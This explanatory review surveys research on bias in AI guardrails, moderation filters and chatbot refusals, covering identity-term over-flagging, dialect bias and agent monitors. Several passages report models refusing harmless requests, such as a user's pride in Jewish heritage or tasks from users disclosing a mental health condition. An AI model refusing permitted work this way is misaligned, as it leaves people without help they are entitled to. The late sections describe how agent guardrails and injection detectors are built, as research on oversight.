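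None of these image studies varied both the object and the race of the person holding it, as the shooter task does. A direct equivalent would edit the same photograph so that a Black man or a white man held either a gun or a phone, then ask the model whether he was armed. It would give a hit rate and a false positive rate for each group. Blurring the object by different amounts would show whether race has more influence on the model's answer as the object gets harder to see.

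Police video is an obvious place to run such a test. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tried several AI systems on 27 public recordings from British officers' body cameras. The system that performed best overall attributed 27.7% of spoken lines to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% of the events it reported weren't supported by the footage. The annotators didn't label anyone's perceived race, gender or age, so there are no error rates by group.

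## Do guardrails over-flag messages that mention certain groups?

A guardrail can block a message because it mentions a group, even when the message doesn't describe anyone suspicious. For example, it might block a teenager's message about coming out or a student's question about how to answer a joke about Muslims.

Researchers noticed the problem in early classifiers for toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones that might drive people out of a discussion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) worked on a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

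### How a word becomes evidence

The cause was the training comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 19% for "muslim". The rates for "black" and "white" were 11% and 12%, close to the average.

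So the word did predict toxicity in that data, and a classifier trained on the data would learn to use it. To learn that the insults around the word matter and the word itself does not, the classifier needed plenty of harmless comments containing the word. By the same arithmetic, only about 270 of some 115,000 harmless comments contained it. Dixon and colleagues also found that toxic comments tended to be short, so a brief, friendly statement of identity resembled them in both its length and its use of the word.

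Machine-learning researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut. It works on most of the training examples, so training doesn't correct it, but it wrongly flags harmless messages that contain the word. Adding harmless examples of the word to the training data can weaken the shortcut.

A threat monitor could learn a similar shortcut from different words. If violent messages in its training data mention mosques more often than harmless ones do, the word "mosque" will raise a message's score. The studies in this section don't test for this because they cover hate speech, toxicity or unsafe content in general, not plans for violence.

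Commercial products had the same weakness years later. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used five million queries to test five moderation services that websites use to screen comments, including those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They over-flagged content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as replies that challenged hate speech. They also missed a lot of hate speech that used coded language instead of obvious keywords, an error that relying on particular words would also produce. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better than the rest. Some of the models dated from 2023, so the current services may behave differently.

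Small language models can still wrongly flag sentences like the one about the gay man. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked several models whether to flag a sentence whose writer said that coming out to their parents was extremely hard but also liberating. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged it, but Gemma 2 9B did not.

The sentence came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups. On 100 harmless ToxiGen statements, the false positive rate ranged from 1% for OLMo 2 7B to 94% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither rate is strong evidence about the effect of identity words, because OLMo rarely flagged anything, missing 72% of the toxic statements, and Llama flagged nearly everything, including every harmless item in a test about everyday moral choices. The format of the question was part of the problem. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag",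 Llama's false positive rate on another test fell from 97% to 33%.

Specialised guardrails raised fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of the harmless items across six tests, though it missed 34.5% of the harmful ones. Hu did not compare error rates between groups.

### Sentences from the web

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared mentions of different groups in ordinary text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They tested three guardrails and four filters of the kind developers use to remove unwanted text from training data, including a list of sexual words. To identify whom a sentence mentioned, they searched for group terms and looked up named people in Wikidata, a public database.

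The table shows the percentage of sentences that the word list and the three guardrails flagged.

| Sentences mentioning | Sexual word list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 66.9 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
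| Central Americans | 99.3 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

All three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often than sentences about cisgender people and men. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of the content the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept was a review praising a film's "African-American drag queen".

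These percentages are far higher than the rates for ordinary text because the group comparison covers only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues don't break down the results for those sentences by group, though they are closer to what most people write. The study also counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as a flag, which raises that guardrail's percentages.

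The sentences also differ in ways besides the group they mention. Those about transgender people were much more likely to contain a word from the sexual word list, and the guardrails tended to flag the same sentences as that list. If Llama Guard flagged 44% of the sentences with a listed word, regardless of group, and no others, it would flag 21.5% of the sentences about cisgender people, which is its actual rate, and 34% of those about transgender people. That would account for about three-quarters of the gap even if the word "transgender" had no effect on flagging.

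Differences in content can't be the whole explanation. The list of sexual words matched 67% of the sentences about non-binary people, yet Llama Guard flagged them no more often than sentences about men. But differences in content are the most likely reason for the extreme result for Central Americans. The list matched 99.3% of the sentences about that group, so the sample probably contains many near-identical advertisements or pornographic pages.

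The 91.3% figure also needs careful interpretation. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are probably more borderline than a typical flagged sentence. The two students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences. They were deciding whether to remove text from a collection, not whether a chatbot should respond to it. For example, one student wanted to keep an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. A company could accept that argument and still want its guardrail to flag the advertisement. The published result also does not show whether the students disagreed with the guardrails more often about transgender people than about others, so it can't establish a gap in false alarms.

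The filters could make later guardrails worse. If the filters remove more harmless text about transgender people than about others, the remaining training text will contain fewer harmless uses of the word "transgender". A shortage of harmless uses produced the shortcut in the Wikipedia classifier.

### The same sentence with a different group

Wang and Song avoided these differences in content with their 421 identical templates. For each of the seven groups, they calculated an excess error:

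Δ_g = (1/|T|) × Σ_t [e_tg − (1/6) × Σ_(h≠g) e_th]

Here *T* is the set of templates, and *e_tg* is 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g* and 0 otherwise. The second sum counts the errors on the same template for the other six groups. If a model wrongly flags a harmless template only when it mentions Black people, that template adds 1 to the total for Black people. The template adds nothing if the model flags it for every group, and subtracts one-sixth if the model flags it only for one other group. Dividing the total by the number of templates gives the difference between the group's error rate and the average for the other six.

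The false-alarm result depended considerably on the measure. On the full test suite, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But some items in the suite exist only for certain groups, such as reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves in a friendly way. These accounted for eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people. On the shared templates, the excess was 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8).

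Only 96 of the shared templates are harmless, so that excess amounts to three or four extra false alarms. Four models and seven groups give 28 such comparisons, and chance alone would make one or two of the intervals exclude zero. The excess is therefore weak evidence that GLM reacts to the mention of Black people. The near-zero results for most other groups are also weak evidence of fairness, since 96 sentences are too few to reveal a difference of a percentage point or two.

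Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Both intervals are well above zero, and the wording was identical across groups, so the content of the test can't explain the gaps.

Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech to the prompt that listed sex among the protected characteristics. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition had a clear effect on immigrants because it didn't list immigration status. Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its output for some of the new errors gave immigrants' absence from the list as the reason. An operator who lists protected groups in a guardrail's policy may therefore lose protection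 for groups left off the list without gaining much for those on it.

Misses of this kind may matter less for a threat monitor. With the definition in its prompt, DeepSeek judged a statement about murdering "that woman" not to be hate speech, but it recognised the violent intent towards her. It treated the same threat against a member of any other group as hate speech. A policy against violence of any kind would not require that distinction, though nobody has run these templates with a threat policy.

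The study is also limited because all four models come from Chinese companies, the templates are short and artificial, and none of the models is a specialised guardrail. Running the same templates through Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard would be useful.

### How can both studies be right?

Stranisci and colleagues found large gaps between groups, while Wang and Song found that most gaps in false alarms disappear when the wording is the same. The studies used different systems and tasks, which could explain some of the difference, but a single guardrail could also produce both results.

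Suppose a guardrail flags 40% of harmless messages about sexual health and 5% of other harmless messages, regardless of which group they mention. If 10% of harmless messages about cisgender people concern sexual health, the guardrail flags 8.5% of harmless messages about them. If the share is 30% for transgender people, it flags 15.5%. An auditor who swaps "cisgender" for "transgender" in a fixed set of sentences would find no difference, even though the guardrail is nearly twice as likely to flag harmless messages about transgender people.

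The person whose message gets blocked loses just as much whether the guardrail reacts to the word "transgender" or to the topic, but the remedy differs. If it reacts to the word, the sender can show this by changing that one word and getting the message through, and the operator has to stop the guardrail from treating the word as a sign of danger. If it reacts to the topic, the changed message will be blocked too, so an appeal that relies on it will fail. The operator then has to improve how the guardrail handles questions about sexual health, which would help everyone who asks them, and transgender people most.

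A rule that looks neutral may also cause more false alarms for some people when messages quote abuse. One of Wang and Song's models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it. The errors were spread evenly across the groups, so an identity swap would not reveal a problem. In real use, though, people who receive a lot of abuse probably quote it more often, when they report it or ask for advice, so they would get more of the false alarms.

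An operator therefore needs error rates on real harmless messages as well as tests with swapped sentences. For reclaimed slurs, and often for dialect, whether a message should be flagged also depends on who wrote it.

### Which requests do chatbots refuse?

Chatbots also act as their own guardrails when they refuse a request. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether chatbots protect all groups equally. They wrote out 800 templates for harmful requests, such as asking for a text that mocks a group, and filled in each template once for each of 41 groups. They sent these 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested Gemini with two safety settings.

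Refusing is the correct response to these requests, so a lower refusal rate means more misses. The models most often refused requests that targeted transgender people, Mexicans, Jews and Muslims. They more often wrote harmful text about men, Americans, Canadians, the French and Taoists. Because the templates were identical, apart from random variation in the models' answers, the group must have caused the differences. Requests that targeted women were also among those refused less often, which fits Wang and Song's result for hate speech. GPT-4o was an exception, with no significant difference between genders.

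When a prompt combined two identities, the more protected one usually had more influence on whether the models refused. For example, the models generally refused requests about American transgender women about as often as requests about transgender women.

Khorramrouz and Levy identified refusals partly with keywords and partly by asking each model to classify its own answers. Compared with human labels, this method was very accurate for outright refusals but poor at telling full compliance from an answer with a disclaimer, so the refusal rates are more reliable than the split between those two kinds of answer. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, and newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested.

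This caution can lead models to refuse harmless prompts that mention certain groups. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models, partly on about 125,000 harmless ToxiGen statements. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of them overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. In one case, a user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, and Llama 3 8B replied that it could not give a response that might seem discriminatory.

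Other models refused far fewer of the harmless statements, with Qwen 2.5 7B refusing 3.3% and DeepSeek-R1-7B refusing 0.9%. Two judge models produced nearly the same refusal rates, so the method of classifying answers is unlikely to explain the differences between chatbots. The differences between groups are less certain because ToxiGen's statements about Jewish people differ from its statements about Latinos or women, and the statistical adjustment corrects for each group's share of toxic prompts but not for wording.

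The two audits suggest that some models have a lower criterion for text about Jewish people. These models refuse more harmful requests, which protects the group, but they also silence it by refusing more harmless ones. Wang and Song's result for women looks like the reverse, with a higher criterion and less protection. But the evidence about Jewish people comes from different prompts and from models of different sizes, so a difference in sensitivity could also contribute. A proper test would give one model harmful and harmless versions of the same templates for every group, as the crossed design does.

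Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups, but their figures offer little support for this as a general pattern. Airavata, a small Indian model, complied with 9.0% of the toxic prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. Most of the other models complied with less than 1% of these prompts, a rate no higher than theirs for several racial or religious groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied least often with prompts about mental disability (0.05%) and most often with prompts about Jewish people (0.59%).

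In their comparison of 21 models on borderline requests, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.2%. Making a given model refuse more readily should still prevent some harm, but an operator who can choose between models may be able to reduce both errors at once.

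## Do guardrails trust some writers less than others?

A guardrail can also react to cues about the writer, such as a stated identity or a dialect, even when the message has nothing to do with them.

### Annotators who misread a dialect

Some of the earliest evidence came from the data that developers use to train hate-speech detectors. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied how annotators respond to African American English. In several widely used datasets, tweets with features of this dialect tended to have higher toxicity ratings. Models trained on this data learned the pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in the dialect or if its writer self-identified as African American.

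Annotators were part of the cause. They were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was in African American English. The wording was the same, so annotators who weren't told had presumably misread some tweets, though a few who were told may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced.

In the weapon identification task, by contrast, drawing attention to race increased people's bias. One possible reason is that knowing the dialect helps a reader understand the tweet, while knowing a person's race doesn't help a participant judge whether an object is a gun.

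### Users who introduce themselves

The identity a user states can also affect whether a chatbot refuses a request. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests. Each conversation began with a short biography and then made a request that the model sometimes refused, such as a question about how people cheat on tests.

For political requests, the user's politics affected refusals most. GPT-3.5 refused right-leaning requests 44% of the time for conservatives and 76% for liberals. It refused left-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals.

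Requests for illegal or restricted information are closer to what a threat monitor checks. For these requests, the user's politics made no significant difference, but the model refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than any other ethnic group. It refused people aged 55 to 64 less often than younger users. The difference between Black and white users was just short of statistical significance (p = .052).

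GPT-3.5's refusals also seemed to depend on the user's football team. The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5 percentage points for requests for restricted information, 7 for right-leaning requests and 10 for left-leaning ones. It generally treated fans of teams with conservative supporters more like declared conservatives, but that can't explain the Chargers result, because it refused Chargers fans more often on both left-leaning and right-leaning requests.

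Some of these gaps may come from the biographies themselves. ChatGPT wrote only five for each identity. The Asian American ones always named the family's country of origin, while the Black and white ones often didn't. The biographies also failed a null test of the kind described earlier, because refusals of restricted information differed significantly between two sets for the same race. The researchers also kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and not others, so the gaps are probably larger than in ordinary use.

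### The same words in two dialects

People rarely describe themselves at the start of a chat, but they always write in some dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how language models react to dialect when nobody mentions race. They adapted the matched-guise method, in which sociolinguists play listeners recordings in two dialects and ask them to judge the speakers' character.

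The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation starts "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives coming next. The association between an adjective *x* and the dialect can be written as

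q(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ log[P(x | aᵢ) / P(x | sᵢ)]

where *aᵢ* is the prompt with the dialect version of tweet *i*, *sᵢ* is the prompt with the standard version, and *n* is the number of pairs. A positive value means that the model links the adjective more strongly with speakers of the dialect.

Across 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives linked with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models' adjectives included "lazy", "stupid" and "aggressive". But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant".

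The models then decided imaginary criminal trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence for 27.7% of dialect users and 22.8% of standard English users. In both experiments, the dialect raised the odds of the harsher outcome by roughly 30%.

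No one could reach a correct verdict from these tweets, so the experiment doesn't give a false positive rate. The effect would probably be smaller in clearer cases.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested text in other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text with random errors. Neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard spelling could explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and text with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

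### Does the pattern hold in later models?

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini rate each of the same tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated the dialect versions as less articulate, less polite and more aggressive, but most of the gaps were small or moderate. The gap for "articulate" was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

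The gaps grew when the two versions appeared side by side, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Most monitors score one message or account at a time, so the smaller gaps are more relevant to them. But a system that decides which flagged accounts reviewers see first might compare them directly.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are fair when someone names the group. In side-by-side comparisons, stating which tweet was in African American English increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. When the models saw one tweet at a time, stating the dialect slightly reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. These tests named a dialect rather than a race, but *Aligning to What?* (2025) named the race and found negative associations with African Americans in every model it tested. The contrast Hofmann and colleagues found between polite statements and hidden prejudice therefore does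 not always hold.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to Nigeria. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured which adjectives the models linked with each variety, using words that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. The models linked African American English with "shady" and Nigerian Pidgin with "foreign" and "dangerous". They linked Nigerian Standard English with fewer negative adjectives than they did standard American English, so the models weren't simply reacting to signs that the writer was Nigerian.

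These effects were small, only modestly larger than the effects of swapping trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Nigerian Pidgin also made "loud" and "quiet" more likely by nearly the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype.

### Stating an identity or sounding like it

The matched-guise studies measure associations, which may not affect what a chatbot does. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared stated identities with dialect in a task that a model could refuse. Haq and Saldías asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and collected more than 24,000 responses.

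In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) or standard English. The sentence to complete was always in standard English.

Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be Black rather than white. The prompts differed by one word, so the stated race must have caused the gap. Qwen refused none of the prompts, so the result comes from a single model.

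Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that gets past safety training. Their counts support this only in part. Most of the refusals were "soft", meaning that Gemma did something other than complete the sentence, such as asking for the full prompt. With about 2,200 responses in each condition, the numbers of soft refusals were:

| How the user wrote | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
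| Said he was Black | 630 |
| Said he was white or Singaporean (two conditions together) | 848 |
| African American English, no biography | 116 |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 |

Users who gave a biography were refused far more often than users who gave none, even when they were white or Singaporean. Compared with standard English and no biography, only Singlish clearly reduced refusals, while African American English did not reduce them.

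The refusals are also weak evidence of suspicion. Only 38 of the 1,743 were outright refusals, and the most (15) came when the user said he was white. Gemma gives a Black user worse service when it asks him for the full prompt, but it may have misunderstood the task rather than treated him as a risk. The biography may also have made Gemma more conversational. In one reply to a user who said he was Black, it completed the sentence and then wished him luck with his sales work.

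### Five dialects and a misspelling control

Filters for image generators provide a more direct test, because they must separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Not Safe for All* (August 2026), Kim, Choi and Kim used GPT-5.4 to translate 2,400 harmless and 2,216 toxic prompts into five dialects of English, then ran every version through three text filters.

The open-source filter NSFW-T raised the most false alarms. The study did not report d′ (sensitivity) or c (response bias), but both can be calculated from the filter's published error rates.

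| Dialect | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 1.64 | −0.36 |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 74.1% | 21.3% | 1.44 | 0.08 |
| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 2.02 | 0.39 |

For African American English, NSFW-T was about as good at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones, but it flagged both more readily. It also flagged more readily for Chicano English, which is associated with Mexican American communities, and its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart (d′) fell by almost half. A higher cut-off could fix most of the problem for African American English, but not the drop in d′ for Chicano English. Harmless Jamaican prompts, however, raised fewer false alarms than standard ones.

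To test whether unfamiliar text was the cause, Kim and colleagues added random misspellings to the standard prompts. They kept adding errors until each misspelt prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version was, measuring distance with CLIP, a model that represents text as numbers. Random errors didn't have the same effect on the NSFW-T filter as dialect. For the prompts matched to Chicano English, the misspellings lowered its false positive rate by 0.12 percentage points, while the dialect raised it by 28.17. The study's headline figure is the difference, 28.29 points.

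The control result was different for LatentGuard, another open filter. African American English raised its false positive rate by 4.3 points, but misspellings that changed the text as much raised it by 3.1, so most of the increase could be a reaction to unusual text. LatentGuard's detection rate for toxic prompts was also 15.1 points higher in African American English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, although those prompts were toxic.

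OpenAI's moderation filter had the opposite problem. It caught 30.0% of the toxic prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Misspellings accounted for more than a third of the drop for African American English and about 60% of the drop for Jamaican English. The filter almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect. In German, it caught 31.9% of toxic prompts in the standard language and 24.1% in Bavarian.

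The result for Chicano English needs some caution because translation seems to have changed the harmless prompts much more than the toxic ones. The harmless prompts had a CLIP similarity of 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.90 for the toxic prompts. Two unrelated harmless prompts on the same subject scored 0.56. The harmless versions may have contained far more dialect, which would make the filter seem worse at telling the two kinds apart. When the researchers had another model translate the prompts back into standard English, they found little change in meaning, but no native speakers checked the translations. The filters are also designed to detect sexual, violent and other unsafe images, not signs that the writer plans to hurt someone.

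### What causes dialect bias?

Biased labels are the best-supported explanation for over-flagging in hate-speech detectors. Sap and colleagues found the bias in the training data and showed that annotators labeled text differently when told its dialect. A classifier that learned to treat a dialect as a sign of hate speech would have a lower criterion for flagging its speakers without necessarily losing sensitivity, as in the NSFW-T results for African American English. But nobody has shown that biased labels caused those results.

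Scarce data could explain why models sometimes understand a dialect poorly. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, gave seven models the same exam questions in standard and African American English. GPT-4's accuracy on humanities questions fell from 80.4% to 68.7% in the dialect. A model that struggles with exam questions in a dialect may also misread a joke in it. Kim and colleagues found that a filter trained only on standard English flagged too many harmless dialect prompts.

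Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of .92 between how hard a language variety was for the models to process and how negatively the models rated it, but the correlation is based on only four varieties, too few to rule out chance. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, which is evidence against a simple link between processing difficulty and prejudice. Training models on more dialect text may not reduce prejudice if much of that text mocks the people who speak the dialect.

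Later training can add to the problem. A reward model scores a chatbot's draft replies during training to teach it to write the kind people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies where the better one was known. When the researchers translated the prompts and replies into African American English, the models chose the better reply about 4 percentage points less often. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, for example, a reward model preferred a sympathetic, helpful answer over a refusal in standard English, but preferred the refusal when both replies were in the dialect.

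All 17 reward models also gave lower scores to the translated replies than to the originals. On text written by people, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. Some of the lower scores for the translated replies may therefore be due to awkward machine translation rather than the dialect. Reward models score replies rather than users, so their bias would affect a threat monitor only indirectly.

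Safety training that concentrates on explicit words could leave dialect bias in place. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was further trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives each model linked with African Americans on a scale from −2 (unfavourable) to 2 (favourable). When the group was named explicitly, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not significant. The two models may differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But it is plausible that feedback training left the dialect bias in place, because common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat African American English and standard American English equally.

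### Why do filters err in opposite directions?

If a filter has learned to associate a dialect with danger, it gives every message in that dialect a higher score. It may also fail to recognize threats written in the dialect, which lowers the scores of threatening messages. When both happen, whether a threatening message scores higher or lower overall depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose scores average 0 for harmless messages and 2.5 for threatening ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the cut-off is 1.25.

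| Effect of the dialect | False positive rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 89% |
| Raises every score by 0.5 | 23% | 96% |
| Lowers threatening scores by 0.5 | 11% | 77% |
| Both | 23% | 89% |

NSFW-T's results for African American English resemble the second row, and those of OpenAI's filter resemble the third. NSFW-T's results for Chicano English roughly match the fourth row, as false alarms rose sharply but the hit rate barely changed.

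OpenAI's filter has a much stricter cut-off, but this alone doesn't explain why it raised so few false alarms. If African American English had shifted its cut-off as much as it shifted NSFW-T's, the filter would have flagged about 27 of the 2,400 harmless prompts in the dialect, but it flagged only two.

Refusals based on a stated identity need a different explanation, because a sentence like "I'm Black" doesn't make the request harder to understand.

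## Can identity cues bias the guardrails that watch AI agents?

An agentic guardrail may give dozens of verdicts during one task, while a message filter gives one verdict per message. Much of the text the guardrail checks comes from people other than the user, such as customers, suppliers and email senders, and their names and addresses can affect whether the agent finishes its work.

### What the guardrail reads

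*StepGuard* (2026) describes a typical guardrail setup. Before each action, the guardrail receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the agent's earlier actions and their results, and the agent's proposed next action. It has to decide before the action runs, so it can't use the outcome as evidence. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail also receives the agent's current plan, and it can allow a tool call, block it, or send back feedback so the agent can try again.

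Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice. Cues about people could enter at several points.

| What the guardrail receives | Possible cue |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The supplier's name, or the user's dialect |
| The user's profile | Remembered facts about the user's religion, health or nationality |
| The agent's plan | The agent's description of the supplier |
| The tool call | The recipient's name and the script it is in |
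| The returned data | An address or birthplace in a customer record, or the language of the invoice |

Some guardrails receive less than this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier for the company's coding agent that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary, which might sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results that tools return, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate detector checks those results. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

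If a payment agent had a guardrail like this, a birthplace in a customer record wouldn't reach the classifier unless the agent copied it into a tool call, but the recipient's name would reach it because the agent can't make the payment without the name.

Detectors that check returned data also raise false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained a planted instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless pages, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15%. The benchmark records each page's language, so researchers could use it to test whether harmless pages in Arabic or Hindi are wrongly flagged more often than English ones.

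Single words can cause false alarms too. *TRACE* (2026) found that most false positives in its tests of agent safety came from mistaking security-related words, such as "disarm", for real violations. A guardrail with this weakness might react to Jihad, an ordinary Arabic given name.

### The same payment to two people

If an agent pays an invoice to Mohammed Hassan instead of Emily Clark, with the same amount and paperwork, a guardrail could react to the name directly. It could also infer from the name that the payment is foreign and treat it as risky for that reason.

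There is good evidence that models infer foreign origin from names. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added a deposit to a bank statement and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Only the sender's name varied. The models picked out the added deposit in 15.7% of cases when the name was English and 74.0% when it was not.

The script had a large effect. The rate was 92.4% for Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in their own scripts, but 52.9% for the same names in Latin letters. GPT-5.5 picked out 70% of the personal names in the three non-Latin scripts and none in Latin letters.

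Saying that a deposit could be foreign doesn't accuse anyone, and there were only ten personal names per language. But being foreign can count against a customer later. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes that official guidance encourages banks to consider residency status, account age and cross-border transfers. These indicators can single out international students, who often have new accounts and receive money from abroad for legitimate reasons.

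Suppose a guardrail stops 10% of harmless payments it classifies as foreign and 1% of other harmless payments. At the rates Toles and colleagues found, it would stop 2.4% of harmless payments involving English names and 7.7% of those involving other names, even though its policy never mentions names.

Names had much less influence in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026). The study tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using profiles that differed only in names that signalled race and gender. Across 7,909 decisions, the only consistent differences between groups were in hiring, where names typical of white men received the lowest scores. These differences were small compared with the random variation between runs. The models made each decision in a single call without tools, so the study tested decision-makers, not the guardrails that check them.

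Morla and colleagues also found an error in their earlier draft that other auditors could easily repeat. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same case. Chance alone makes the six-group gap about 2.25 times as large as the two-run difference, so they had mistaken noise for substantial bias.

### The user's profile

An agent that remembers its user may carry an identity cue into every task. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave agents 176 tasks with no user biography, a bland biography, or the bland biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." On harmless tasks, GPT-5.2's average task-completion score fell from 62.3% with no biography to 55.7% with the bland one and 51.9% with the disclosure. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 59.5% to 50.7% and 44.6%.

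The agents also refused harmless tasks more often, so the lower scores may partly reflect extra caution. Much of the drop came from the biography itself, and the disclosure's effects were modest and often not statistically reliable. These refusals came from the agents themselves, but a separate guardrail that receives the profile could react the same way.

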